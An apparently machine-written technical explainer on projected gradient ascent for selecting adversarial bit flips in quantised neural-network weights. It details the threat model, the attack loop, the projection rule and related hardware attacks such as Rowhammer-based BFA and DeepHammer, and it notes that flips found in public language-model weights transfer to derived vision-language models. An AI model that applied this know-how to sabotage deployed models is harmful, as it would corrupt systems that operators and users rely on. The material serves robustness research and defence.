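# Projected gradient ascent under Hamming-distance constraints for choosing adversarial bit flips in model weights

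## How weights are stored and what a flipped bit does

Projected gradient ascent under Hamming-distance constraints is a method for choosing which bits to flip in a neural network's stored weights so that the network makes as many mistakes as possible. It alternates between moving the weights in the direction that makes the network's answers worse and pulling them back to values an attacker could reach by flipping at most a fixed number of bits. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and used it to measure how badly a few flipped bits can harm a network and to train networks that withstand them better.

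A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as one of ten labels. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and the network in the main experiments has about 5.5 million of them. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network is on examples with known labels. The loss here is cross-entropy, which for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

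The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. One backward pass computes all the entries. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights against the gradient. An attacker who can change the weights moves them along the gradient to raise the loss.

### Fixed-point quantisation

During training a weight is a floating-point number, with many digits of precision. Chips that run trained networks cheaply hold it in a shorter form. In fixed-point quantisation each weight becomes an integer of m bits, usually 8, which leaves 2^m possible values (256 when m is 8). The scheme needs one further number, q_max, the largest absolute weight that it has to represent. Three formulas then define it:

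Δ = q_max / (2^(m−1) − 1)

Q(w) = ⌊w / Δ⌋

Q⁻¹(v) = Δ · v

Δ is the step between neighbouring values. Q divides a weight w by Δ and rounds down to an integer v, the quantised weight. Q⁻¹ multiplies v by Δ to give the de-quantised weight, the real number that v represents. Rounding down loses a little precision. If Δ is 0.001, then 0.0500 and 0.0507 both become the integer 50, and both come back as 0.050.

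The integer needs a sign, and the usual way of writing signed integers in bits is two's complement. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, give the formula, in which b_k is the bit (0 or 1) at position k:

v = −2^(m−1) · b_(m−1) + Σ 2^k · b_k, with the sum running from k = 0 to m − 2

With 8 bits, the lowest seven positions are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top one is worth −128. Stored values therefore run from −128 to 127. (Stutz and colleagues print the lower end as −2^(m−1) − 1, which would be −129. That is a slip, since 8 bits cannot hold it.)

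Take m = 8 and q_max = 0.127, so that Δ = 0.127 / 127 = 0.001. The weight 0.050 becomes the integer 50, in bits 00110010. A single flip can change it in eight ways:

| Position of the flipped bit | Worth of the position | Stored value after the flip | De-quantised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (sign bit) | −128 | −78 | −0.078 |
| 6 | 64 | 114 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 32 | 18 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 16 | 34 | 0.034 |
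| 3 | 8 | 58 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 4 | 54 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 2 | 48 | 0.048 |
| 0 (lowest bit) | 1 | 51 | 0.051 |

Flipping the lowest bit moves the weight by one step, to 0.051, which would barely affect the network's output. Flipping the sign bit moves it by 128 steps, to −0.078, so a positive contribution to the calculation becomes a larger negative one. The sign bit is the most significant bit, meaning that flipping it changes the stored value most, and the change is about q_max for any weight. Relative to the weight's size, this change is largest for small weights. A weight of exactly zero, which contributed nothing, becomes −0.128 when its sign bit flips, which is larger in magnitude than any original weight under the same q_max.

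The Hamming distance between two stored values is the number of bit positions in which they differ, and for a whole network it is the sum over all the weights. It has little to do with numerical distance. The values 50 and −78 are 128 apart, yet their Hamming distance is 1. The values 0 and −1 differ by only 1, but their Hamming distance is 8 because they are stored in two's complement as 00000000 and 11111111. A method that changes weights by numerical amounts but limits the number of flipped bits has to account for this mismatch.

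### Errors from low voltage

The research began as an effort to save energy, rather than to study attacks. Accelerators, chips specialised for running neural networks, keep weights in fast on-chip memory, and reading and moving that data takes a large share of their energy. Dynamic power varies with the square of the supply voltage, so lowering the voltage can save substantial energy. Below a certain voltage, though, some memory cells begin to fail, and the failure rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops further. Stutz and colleagues estimate that if a network could tolerate errors in 1% of its bits, the memory could use roughly 30% less energy.

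Small differences in manufacture decide which cells fail, so the pattern differs from chip to chip. On a given chip, a cell that fails at one voltage will generally fail at lower voltages too. The random error model reproduces both facts by drawing a number between 0 and 1 for every bit of every weight and flipping the bit if the number is no larger than the error rate p. With the same draws, raising p keeps all the earlier flips and adds new ones. Errors on real chips are not always this random. On one of the two chips whose measured errors the paper shows, the failures line up along columns of the memory.

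*Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021), the first paper from this work, appeared at MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems. It covered only random errors and reported energy savings of 20% for a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. Its successor, which Stutz and colleagues posted in April 2021 and revised in June 2022, added errors chosen by an attacker and the projected-gradient attack. It appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

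Stutz and colleagues measure the effect of both random and selected bit errors by robust test error, the share of test examples that the network misclassifies after the bits have flipped. For random errors, they average it over 50 random patterns. For selected errors, they report the highest error from 80 runs of the attack, since an attacker would keep the most damaging attempt. Both measurements use 9,000 test images.

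Most of the figures concern CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The full test set holds exactly 1,000 images of each class, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, so a program that gave every image the same label would be wrong on 90% of them, as would random guessing on average. A network with a robust test error of about 90% is therefore no better than chance.

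Measured this way, details of quantisation that seem too dull to matter turn out to matter a good deal. Stutz and colleagues trained 8-bit networks with several variants of the scheme and then flipped 0.5% of the bits at random:

| Quantisation scheme | Test error without flips | Robust test error at p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One q_max for the whole network | 4.63% | 90.71% |
| A separate q_max for each layer | 4.36% | 24.76% |
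| Separate range for each layer, not necessarily centred on zero | 4.36% | 40.78% |
| The same, with unsigned integers | 4.42% | 17.00% |
| The same, with rounding to the nearest integer | 4.32% | 11.28% |

The large gap between the first two rows arises because a flipped sign bit moves a weight by about q_max. If one q_max is set by the largest weight in the whole network, a flip in a layer of small weights produces a value far outside that layer's normal range. Rounding down approximates the weights slightly more coarsely. Training can compensate for this, so the ordinary test error barely moves, but the compensation stops working once bits start to flip. Stutz and colleagues call the last variant robust quantisation, and their undefended baseline in the experiments on selected flips already uses it. The formulas with signed integers and rounding down describe the simplest variant.

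Bit flips cause a different kind of error from quantisation, not just a larger one. In an 8-bit network with robust quantisation, the signal-to-noise ratio of the weights is about 33.6 decibels, so the weights have some 2,300 times the power of the rounding error. Flipping 1% of the bits at random lowers the ratio to −0.65 decibels, at which point the errors have more power than the weights.

### Errors that someone selects

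An adversarial bit error is a flip that an attacker chooses for the damage it does. Someone who lowers a chip's voltage causes random errors, even if they mean harm, because the chip's manufacture determines which bits fail.

Chosen bit flips do far more damage than random ones. A network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights stores 44 million bits, so a random error rate of 0.05% flips about 22,000 of them. At that rate, a network with robust quantisation has an average robust test error of 5.10%, less than a percentage point above its error with no flips. When Stutz and colleagues selected the bits with their attack, 320 flips raised the error of such a network to 91.18%. The first figure is an average and the second a worst case, but that difference cannot explain a gap this large. Almost all the bits in a network are harmless to flip one at a time or in small random groups. The attacker has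 to find the few hundred that are not, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

Stutz and colleagues define an adversary who "has full access to the DNN, its weights and gradients" (a DNN is a deep neural network) and also knows the quantisation scheme, Q. The only limits are a flip budget, which caps the total number of flips in the network, and a maximum of one flip per weight. The attacker needs the weights to compute a gradient with respect to them, and needs Q to know which real number a flipped integer will represent. The attacker also needs some labelled examples to compute the loss, and 100 images sufficed in the experiments.

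Security researchers call this a white-box attack. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the American standards agency NIST (2025) contrasts it with the black-box attack, in which the attacker can at most send queries to the system and see the answers, and with a range of gray-box attacks in between. NIST acknowledges that white-box assumptions are very strong, but argues that studying these attacks helps test a system against the worst case and evaluate proposed defences fairly. Stutz and colleagues argue similarly. They assume the attacker can flip a chosen bit, do not carry out an attack on real memory, and acknowledge that their attacker is somewhat stronger than a realistic one.

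One part of the assumption has become easier to meet since 2021. Many large language models now have public weights, so anybody can download one and compute its gradients. Wang and colleagues selected bits in three public language models, using the same kind of signed 8-bit quantisation, and flipped them one at a time. With one of the selection methods, 62 of the 64 flips each cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test by at least half. They then flipped bits at the same positions in three image-and-text models that use Mistral-7B as their language component, without looking at those models' weights. In each model, 62 or 63 of the 64 flips cut accuracy on questions about images by at least half.

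Full access to a public model can therefore sometimes substitute for access to a related private model. The same selection method found no comparable bits in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, where none of the 64 bits it selected lowered accuracy by as much as a tenth. Wang and colleagues compared five ways of selecting bits, not including the projected-gradient attack.

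## The set of permitted flips

Choosing which bits to flip is an optimisation problem: among all the stored weights that the attacker's two limits permit, find those that make the loss largest. Stutz and colleagues write it like this:

maximise over ṽ: Σ L(f(x_b; Q⁻¹(ṽ)), y_b), with the sum running from b = 1 to B

subject to: d_H(ṽ, v) ≤ ε, and d_H(ṽ_i, v_i) ≤ 1 for every i

- v is the list of original quantised weights, and v_i is the i-th of them.
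- ṽ is the altered list, which is the only thing the attacker chooses.
- Q⁻¹ converts the stored integers into de-quantised weights.
- f(x_b; Q⁻¹(ṽ)) is the network's output for the image x_b when it runs with those weights.
- y_b is the true label of x_b, and B is the number of images in the batch.
- L is the cross-entropy loss.
- d_H is the Hamming distance, over the whole network in the first constraint and within a single weight in the second.
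- ε is the flip budget.

The admissible set consists of the stored weights that satisfy both constraints. The batch stays fixed throughout a run, so the objective function does not change. Q⁻¹ is also fixed, so the attacker can change the stored integers but not the scale Δ used to convert them to real-valued weights. The attacker cannot change inputs or intermediate results, but can change biases and normalisation parameters, because Stutz and colleagues quantise these along with the other weights.

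The attacker wants to increase the number of mistakes and uses the loss as a proxy. The number of mistakes changes only when an image's predicted label changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction. Cross-entropy does give a direction, but it can rise sharply while adding few mistakes. An image whose correct label gets a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ adds 115 to the sum, as much as 50 images at 10%, but counts as only one mistake.

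A targeted attack keeps both constraints and changes the objective. It replaces every true label with one chosen label and minimises the loss, which pushes the network towards assigning that label to every image.

### How many combinations the limits permit

The CIFAR-10 network has 5,498,378 weights of 8 bits each, or 43,987,024 bits. A budget of 320 flips touches about 0.0007% of them. To flip exactly k bits, the attacker picks k of the W weights and then one of the m bits in each. The number of members in the admissible set is therefore

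N = Σ C(W, k) · m^k, with the sum running from k = 0 to ε

where C(W, k) is the number of ways to choose k weights out of W. The table applies the formula to this network and adds the time it would take to test every member at a (generous) million per second.

| Flip budget ε | Members of the admissible set | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43,987,025 | 44 seconds |
| 2 | about 9.7 × 10¹⁴ | 31 years |
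| 3 | about 1.4 × 10²² | 450 million years |
| 320 | about 3.4 × 10¹⁷⁸¹ | about 10¹⁷⁶⁸ years |

The damage from one flip depends on which others the attacker has made, so testing every flip on its own and then choosing the 320 most damaging may not give the most damaging set. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) describes an attack on real memory in which additional flips beyond the selected ones reduced the loss of accuracy.

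The gradient avoids the counting, because it covers every weight at once, but following it within the admissible set raises a different problem.

### Why the set is not convex

The set of permitted weights is not convex, because a straight line between two of its members can pass outside it. Suppose a network has two weights, both stored as 50, and the budget is one flip. Flipping the sign bit of the first weight gives (−78, 50), and flipping the sign bit of the second gives (50, −78). The limits permit either change. The midpoint between them is (−14, −14). Changing a weight from 50 to −14 takes two flips, so reaching the midpoint takes four and breaks both limits.

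This admissible set has 17 members: the original pair, and eight possible flips in each weight. Any finite set with more than one member is non-convex, because the line between two members passes through points outside the set. The set would still be non-convex if the stored values could be any real numbers and the budget let one weight change. The permitted pairs would then form a cross centred on (50, 50), and a line from one arm to the other would leave the cross.

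Convexity matters because it helps guarantee convergence. Jain and Kar (2017), in *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning*, describe the standard method for minimising a function over a set, which is to take a step against the gradient and then project, or move to the nearest point in the set. If the set is convex, the gradients are bounded, and the function is convex (its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points), then with a suitable step size the average value over the run comes within a tolerance τ of the minimum after on the order of 1/τ² steps. The same guarantee holds for an attacker who maximises a function whose negative is convex.

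The proof relies on the fact that projecting an outside point to the nearest point in a convex set never takes it further from any member of the set, including the best one. So projection cannot undo the progress made by the gradient step.

In the two-weight network, projection can move the attacker away from the most damaging permitted pair. Suppose a gradient step takes the stored pair to (114, 110), where the nearest permitted pair is (114, 50). If the most damaging permitted pair is (50, 114), projection increases the attacker's distance from it from about 64 to about 91. If the step had ended at (114, 114), the two permitted pairs would have been equally near. *Accelerated projected gradient algorithms for sparsity constrained optimization problems* (2022) allows for such ties by defining the projection as a set of points rather than a single point.

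A deep network's loss also has many local maxima as a function of the weights, so an attacker could get stuck at a low one even if the set of permitted flips were convex.

Weaker guarantees do exist for some non-convex sets. Iterative hard thresholding, for example, alternates gradient steps with projection onto the vectors that have at most s non-zero entries. According to *Between hard and soft thresholding* (2018), it is guaranteed to find the best such vector only under strong assumptions, but an earlier analysis shows that it does at least as well as the best vector under some tighter limit on non-zero entries. The equivalent guarantee here would be that an attack with 320 flips does at least as much damage as the best attack with some smaller number. Such guarantees, including the one Jain and Kar prove, still require the objective to curve in a controlled way across the permitted set.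 Stutz and colleagues make no such claim about a network's loss. They call the problem challenging because the set is non-convex, and they run the attack from many random starting points to avoid poor solutions.

The robust test error that the attack finds is a lower bound on the true worst case, because the search can miss harmful flips. A network may be vulnerable to some set of 320 flips even if the attack finds no such set.

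### One flip per weight

Stutz and colleagues say they allow at most one flip per weight because this simplifies the projection. The limit excludes less than 1% of the ways to flip exactly 320 of the network's bits.

An attacker might want to concentrate flips on a few influential weights, but allowing only one flip per weight is a modest restriction. Each bit position is worth at most half as much as the one above it, so after a weight's most significant bit is flipped, a second flip in the same weight changes it by at most half as much as the first. Flipping the most significant bit of another weight in the same layer is usually a better choice, unless one weight matters far more than the rest. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) notes that most recent attacks on quantised networks also assume a single flip in each of several weights.

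With at most one flip per weight, the number of flipped bits equals the number of changed weights, so the flip budget limits how many weights may change. The distance d_H(ṽ, v) is then the L0 norm of ṽ − v, which is the number of non-zero entries (strictly speaking, it is not a norm). This links the problem to work on sparse vectors and to attacks that fool a network by altering only a few pixels of an image. Stutz and colleagues describe their projection as similar to the one in those attacks.

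The two limits still differ. An L0 limit alone would let a changed 8-bit weight take any of the 255 other values, but a single flip can reach only eight of them. For example, one flip can change a weight of 50 to 51 or 54, but not to 52 or 53.

An L-infinity limit instead caps the largest change in any one weight, so every weight may change as long as none changes by more than the limit. The permitted set is a box, which is convex, and projecting onto it means clipping each weight to its allowed range. The next table shows some changes measured in all three ways.

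| Change | Flipped bits (Hamming) | Changed weights (L0) | Largest change, in steps of Δ (L-infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight goes from 50 to −78 | 1 | 1 | 128 |
| One weight goes from 50 to 49 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One weight goes from 0 to −1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 weights go from 50 to 51 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

A tight L-infinity limit would forbid the sign flip in the first row, which makes a large change with a single bit. It would also allow every weight in the CIFAR-10 network to move by one step, which takes at least 5,498,378 flips, about 17,000 times the budget of 320. L-infinity limits suit small errors spread over all the weights, such as rounding, but they poorly describe an attacker limited to a few changes that can each be large.

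### Limits in other attacks

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) had already posed a similar problem in *Bit-Flip Attack* for their attack, BFA, which searches greedily for the most damaging bits. They limit the total Hamming distance across all layers but set no limit for individual weights. They maximize the increase in loss over the original network, which has the same best flips as maximizing the loss itself because the original loss is constant. However, they use the original network's outputs as labels instead of the true labels.

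Hamming distance counts the bits that differ between the original and final weights, not the number of flips made. In one of their runs on a 4-bit network, BFA made 23 flips but left only 21 bits changed, because one flip undid an earlier one.

Because of hardware constraints, Yao and colleagues also limit their search to one flip per memory page, typically a 4-kilobyte block that holds 4,096 8-bit weights. They flip bits with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, and only certain positions in a page are vulnerable to it. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) includes the same limit in its optimisation problem, on the grounds that an attacker is very unlikely to find a page with two vulnerable cells in the right places. Each 8-bit weight lies within one page, so this limit also allows at most one flip per weight.

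For the CIFAR-10 network, the page limit would matter much more than the per-weight limit. Stored one after another, the weights fill 1,343 pages, so 320 flips would fit if they were spread widely. But the final layer has only 2,570 weights, including biases, and these would occupy one page or straddle two, so an attack on that layer alone could make only one or two flips. With a budget of 320 flips, Stutz and colleagues did as much damage to the undefended network by attacking that layer alone as by attacking all the weights.

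Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, separately limit how many parameters the attacker can change and how many bits it can flip in each. Setting the first limit to ε and the second to 1 gives the admissible set of Stutz and colleagues. They try to prove that no permitted flips can change a network's answers over a given range of inputs, which a failed gradient search cannot guarantee. Such proofs are feasible only at a much smaller scale. By default, the attacker can change only one parameter, and the largest networks they test have 5,120 hidden neurons.

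Researchers still limit the total number of flips when attacking much larger models. *TFL* (2026), an attack that changes a language model's answers to selected prompts, is limited to fewer than 50 flips. *ROBBIN* (2026) argues that a small number of flips, in total or per page, does not make an attack realistic. Each memory chip has its own pattern of vulnerable bits, and Rowhammer may flip some that the attacker did not choose.

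## Taking gradient steps on weights that are stored as integers

The search that Stutz and colleagues use comes from attacks on images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, look for such inputs with projected gradient ascent, which repeats this update:

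x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sgn(∇ₓ L(θ, x^t, y)) )

- x^t is the image after t updates, and y is its true label.
- θ stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed.
- ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and sgn replaces each of its entries by +1 or −1.
- α is the step size.
- Π is the projection, which moves the result back into a permitted set around the original image.

They credit the update to earlier work and call it projected gradient descent on the negative loss, which is equivalent to projected gradient ascent on the loss. Their permitted set is an L-infinity box, so projection only clips each pixel value.

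Mądry and colleagues also give a reason to trust the method on images. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images. The runs ended at clearly different altered images with very similar final losses. They conjectured from this and other experiments that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

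That evidence does not apply to stored weights. An attacker alters the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to get that one image misclassified. The network has about 5.5 million weights, and a single altered set of weights has to cause mistakes on thousands of images. The weights must also be integers, and the set of allowed weights is not convex. Stutz and colleagues report that their attack easily gets stuck at poor solutions when the step size is wrong.

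### The loop

The projected-gradient attack takes the original quantised weights v and the flip budget ε. It begins by flipping a random number of bits, between 0 and ε, with at most one in any weight. De-quantising the result gives real-valued weights w̃_q^(0), and the attack makes a floating-point copy of them, w̃^(0). It then repeats five steps, always with the same batch of images:

1. Run the network with the de-quantised weights and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to them: Δ^(t) = Σ ∇_w L(f(x_b; w̃_q^(t)), y_b), with the sum running over the batch.
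2. Add a multiple of the gradient to the floating-point copy: w̃^(t+1) = w̃^(t) + γ · Δ^(t), where γ is the step size.
3. Quantise the copy: ṽ^(t+1) = Q(w̃^(t+1)).
4. Project ṽ^(t+1) onto the admissible set, which keeps at most ε changed weights and one flipped bit in each.
5. De-quantise the result to get w̃_q^(t+1), the weights for the next gradient.

(Δ^(t) is the gradient here, not the quantisation step Δ.)

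Stutz and colleagues run 100 iterations when they evaluate a network. Their pseudocode returns the weights from the last iteration, but in the supplementary material they keep the weights from whichever iteration had the highest loss on the batch. This is safer because the loss can fall from one iteration to the next.

The attack therefore keeps two versions of the real-valued weights. The network runs on the de-quantised version, which always corresponds to a permitted set of flips. The floating-point copy only accumulates updates. In the pseudocode, projection never resets this copy, so it can drift well outside the admissible set. If projection returns a weight to its original value, the copy still holds that weight's accumulated change, and projection may allow the weight to change in a later iteration.

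### Why the attack needs a floating-point copy

The quantisation function Q is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient computed through it would be zero for nearly every weight. *PARQ* (2025) describes the standard way to avoid this in training, the straight-through estimator, which treats Q as if it left the weights unchanged. The attack does the equivalent by computing a gradient at the de-quantised weights and adding it to the floating-point copy.

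Rounding can also erase small updates. Suppose the quantisation step is 0.001, a weight is 0.050, and every update adds 0.0002. If the attack stored only integers and rounded to the nearest integer after each update, it would turn 0.0502 back into 50 every time and the weight would never change. The copy goes from 0.0502 to 0.0504 to 0.0506, and the stored integer becomes 51 at the third update. *Training Quantized Nets* (Li, De and colleagues, 2017) describes the same failure in training, where rounding after each update can leave the weights at their starting values if the updates are much smaller than the quantisation step.

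The remedy, keeping a real-valued copy of the weights, also comes from training. In *BinaryConnect*, Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015) ran networks and computed their gradients with weights that could take only two values, but applied the updates to the real-valued copy. On CIFAR-10, the simpler of their two versions had a test error of 9.90%, against 10.64% for the same network with ordinary weights and no regularisation. So gradients computed at very coarse weights can still accumulate into useful updates. The projected-gradient attack changes the weights to raise the loss instead of lowering it, and adds the projection.

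It is less clear how much the protection against rounding matters in the attack. Stutz and colleagues rescale each layer's gradient so that its largest entry is 1, and they found that a step size of 1 works reasonably well. In a network trained with its weights clipped between −0.05 and 0.05, the quantisation step is at most about 0.0004, so the largest update in a layer is about 2,500 quantisation steps. Rounding would erase only updates to weights whose gradient is less than about 1/5,000 of the layer's largest, and projection would discard most of those changes anyway. The copy's record of earlier gradients may well matter more, since it lets a weight that keeps receiving moderate updates overtake one that received a single large update.

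The stored weights can keep changing even after the real-valued copy has settled. Li and colleagues point out that if a real-valued weight settles near the boundary between two quantised values, a tiny change can push the quantised weight from one to the other. In the attack, a small change in the copy can also alter which weights remain after projection. This is another reason to keep the best iteration rather than the last.

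### How far to trust the gradient

The gradient predicts the loss well only for very small changes in the weights. For a change δ_i in each weight, with g_i the corresponding entry of the gradient, the estimate is

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + Σ g_i · δ_i

The linear approximation leaves out the curvature term, which grows with the square of the change in a weight. If this term is 1% as large as the gradient term when a weight moves by one quantisation step, it is 128% as large when a sign flip moves the weight by 128 steps, half the range of an 8-bit integer. *MCEL* (2026) notes that a flip cannot take a quantised weight outside its set of permitted values, so the error is bounded, but half the range is still far too large a move for a local approximation.

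Flips also interact. Suppose the network's output is the product of two weights in successive layers, both 0.050, so the output is 0.0025. Flipping the sign bit of either weight changes it to −0.078 and lowers the output by 0.0064. The gradient predicts this change exactly because the product is linear in each weight. For both flips together, it predicts a fall of 0.0128, but the output rises by about 0.0036 because −0.078 times −0.078 is about 0.0061. An attacker who used one gradient to choose both flips would therefore raise the output when trying to lower it.

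Real networks have many layers and millions of such products. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) rank flips by the gradient times the change in the weight. They acknowledge that a gradient computed only once ignores interactions among the chosen flips. Selected flips can also easily raise the loss to ten or a hundred times its value on the original weights, as Stutz and colleagues found.

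The loop partly addresses this. It recomputes the gradient at every iteration with the current flips in place, so each gradient reflects their effect on the network. It also measures the loss directly and uses that measurement, rather than a gradient-based estimate, to choose the best iteration. BFA, by Rakin and colleagues, relies on gradients even less. It uses them only to shortlist bits in each layer, then flips the shortlisted bits on trial and compares the actual losses.

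The gradient is a reasonable guide to which weights to try next, but it is a poor predictor of how much damage a set of flips will do. A weight with a small gradient may still be unsafe to flip, because the loss may be flat near the original value and steep further away.

### Untargeted and targeted objectives

The loop as set out above is the untargeted attack. For the targeted attack, with y_t as the chosen label and the same limits on flips, the problem is

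minimise over ṽ: Σ L(f(x_b; Q⁻¹(ṽ)), y_t), with the sum running from b = 1 to B

The loop is the same except that it uses y_t in place of the true labels and moves the copy against the gradient instead of along it.

On paper the targeted attack looks weaker. Even if it succeeds completely, the error reaches only about 90%, while an untargeted attack could in principle get every image wrong. In practice it did more damage to all three of the CIFAR-10 networks on which Stutz and colleagues compared the two, with 320 flips allowed anywhere in the network:

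| Network | Test error without flips | Highest error, untargeted | Highest error, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantisation only | 4.89% | 8.54% | 91.18% |
| With weight clipping at 0.05 | 5.34% | 24.04% | 35.20% |
| With weight clipping and AdvBET | 5.54% | 10.01% | 20.20% |

AdvBET (adversarial bit error training) trains the network on flips that the attack has found. The targeted attack shows that the undefended network is by far the least robust of the three, although it would have ranked as the most robust if only the untargeted attack on all the weights had been run.

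Stutz and colleagues attribute the difference to the targeted attack directly optimizing for a constant label, which they say is the easiest way to raise the error. The shape of the cross-entropy loss probably also contributes. Its gradient with respect to the logit of the label in the objective has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. The undefended network is about 97% confident on average. For an image it classifies correctly with that confidence, the gradient has size 0.03 under the untargeted objective, but close to 1 under the targeted objective if y_t is a different label. Rescaling the total gradient does not remove the imbalance between images, so a few uncertain or misclassified ones can dominate the untargeted attack's early steps.

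### Separate images for search and evaluation

The attack computes its losses and gradients on 100 test images, and Stutz and colleagues measure robust test error on 9,000 others. For comparison, they ran BFA's search on the last 100 test images and evaluated the result on the first 9,000.

An attack on a single image needs no such split, because the attacker only wants that image misclassified. Flipped weights affect every image the network classifies, so the attack has to be tested on images that weren't used in the search. Stutz and colleagues describe finding the flips as a kind of training, and it carries the usual risk of overfitting. With about 10¹⁷⁸¹ permitted combinations and only 100 images, the search could settle on flips that depend on peculiarities of those images, and the error on the same 100 would then overstate the damage. The high errors on the 9,000 show that the flips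 found on a small sample also cause errors on other images.

The separation is not quite complete. The reported figure is the highest error from 80 runs, so the evaluation images are also used to choose which run to report. With 9,000 images the effect is small. If all 80 runs were equally harmful, chance would raise the maximum by little more than a percentage point.

The choice of search images may matter more. Rakin and colleagues drew 128 CIFAR-10 images at random for each run of BFA and withheld the rest of the data from the attacker. In five such runs on one 8-bit ResNet-32, BFA needed between 8 and 31 flips to push accuracy below 11%. If the projected-gradient attack is similarly sensitive, a different set of 100 images might yield more damaging flips, and restarts that reuse the same images would not find them.

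## Projecting back onto the permitted flips

A single gradient step can change the stored values of millions of weights, many of them by several bits. Stutz and colleagues write the projection back into the admissible set as a small optimisation problem of its own, which the attack has to solve at every iteration:

minimise over ṽ′: ‖Q⁻¹(ṽ) − Q⁻¹(ṽ′)‖²

subject to: d_H(ṽ′_i, v_i) ≤ 1 for every i, and d_H(ṽ′, v) ≤ ε

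- ṽ is the list after the gradient step and quantisation.
- ṽ′ is the projected list, which the attack is looking for.
- ‖·‖² is the squared distance, the sum over all weights of the squared difference between the two de-quantised values.

The objective is to keep the projected weights ṽ′ as close as possible to ṽ, the weights after the gradient step, subject to constraints on how ṽ′ differs from v, the original quantised weights.

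The constraints limit the number of flipped bits, but the objective is a squared distance between real-valued weights. A difference of n quantisation steps adds (nΔ)² to that distance, and the step size Δ varies from layer to layer. A ten-step difference therefore adds 100 times as much in a layer with Δ = 0.001 as in one with Δ = 0.0001.

The gradient step sets how far each weight should move, and projection preserves those moves as closely as the constraints allow. The projection problem does not include the loss, so it does not account for which moves would do the most damage.

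### The two-step rule

The squared distance has one term per weight, (Q⁻¹(ṽ_i) − Q⁻¹(ṽ′_i))², which depends only on the value chosen for that weight. The per-weight limit also applies to each weight separately. Only the flip budget, which limits how many weights may change, makes the choice for one weight depend on the choices for the others.

Stutz and colleagues argue that, because the objective and the constraint set are separable in this way, the problem divides into two smaller ones: choosing which weights stay changed, and choosing a permitted value for each of them. Their rule has one step for each:

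1. Rank the weights by the size of their change, |Q⁻¹(v_i) − Q⁻¹(ṽ_i)|. Keep the ε largest changes and reset every other weight to its original value.
2. In each kept weight, compare the bits of ṽ_i with those of v_i. If more than one bit differs, keep only the highest changed bit and restore the rest.

According to Stutz and colleagues, these two steps solve the projection problem. The highest changed bit is the highest of the bits that differ, which may not be the weight's most significant bit.

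Suppose a network has three weights, stored as unsigned 4-bit integers, and the flip budget is 2. The four bit positions are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1.

| Weight | Original value | After the gradient step | Size of change | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 (0101) | 7 (0111) | 2 | 5 (0101) |
| Second | 9 (1001) | 13 (1101) | 4 | 13 (1101) |
| Third | 2 (0010) | 7 (0111) | 5 | 6 (0110) |

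The gradient step has changed four bits, twice the budget. The second and third weights changed the most, so the first goes back to 5, even though its new value was only one flip away. The second differs from its original in one bit and stays at 13. The third differs in two bits, worth 4 and 1. The rule keeps the higher bit and restores the lower, which gives 6. The result has two flipped bits, in different weights.

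With a quantisation step of 1, the squared distance between the projected values and those after the gradient step is 2² + 0² + 1² = 5. The attack computes its next gradient with the weights at 5, 13 and 6, but its floating-point copy still holds the first weight at about 7. Further updates in the same direction could therefore bring that weight into the top two.

In an 8-bit network, two stored values with the same top bit differ by at most 127, so a gradient step that moves a weight by 128 or more must change its top bit. The second step of the rule keeps the changed bit. A weight that still rounds to its original integer counts as unchanged.

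The projection needs no extra pass through the network. Stutz and colleagues note that the bit comparison is easy to run in parallel because it treats each weight independently.

### The same idea in attacks on images

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, used a similar projection to fool image classifiers by changing a few pixels. The attacker may change at most k pixels, each to any colour. A pixel counts as changed if any of its three colour values changes.

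Croce and Hein also look for the nearest permitted point in squared distance, and they also treat the pixels separately at first. Let x be the original image and y the result of the gradient step, with i numbering the pixels and j the three colour values. Leaving the limit on pixels aside, the best permitted colour for each pixel comes from clipping its values to the range from 0 to 1:

z_ij = max(0, min(y_ij, 1))

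They then compute how much closer to y the result would be if pixel i took this colour instead of its original one:

φ_i = Σ (y_ij − x_ij)² − Σ (y_ij − z_ij)², with both sums running over j

The projection keeps the changes to the k pixels with the largest φ_i and resets the other pixels to their original values. Suppose two pixels in a greyscale image both start at 0.4, and the gradient step takes one to 1.2 and the other to 0.9. The first is clipped to 1.0, so its φ is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60. The second needs no clipping, so its φ is 0.25. If k is 1, the first pixel becomes white and the second returns to 0.4.

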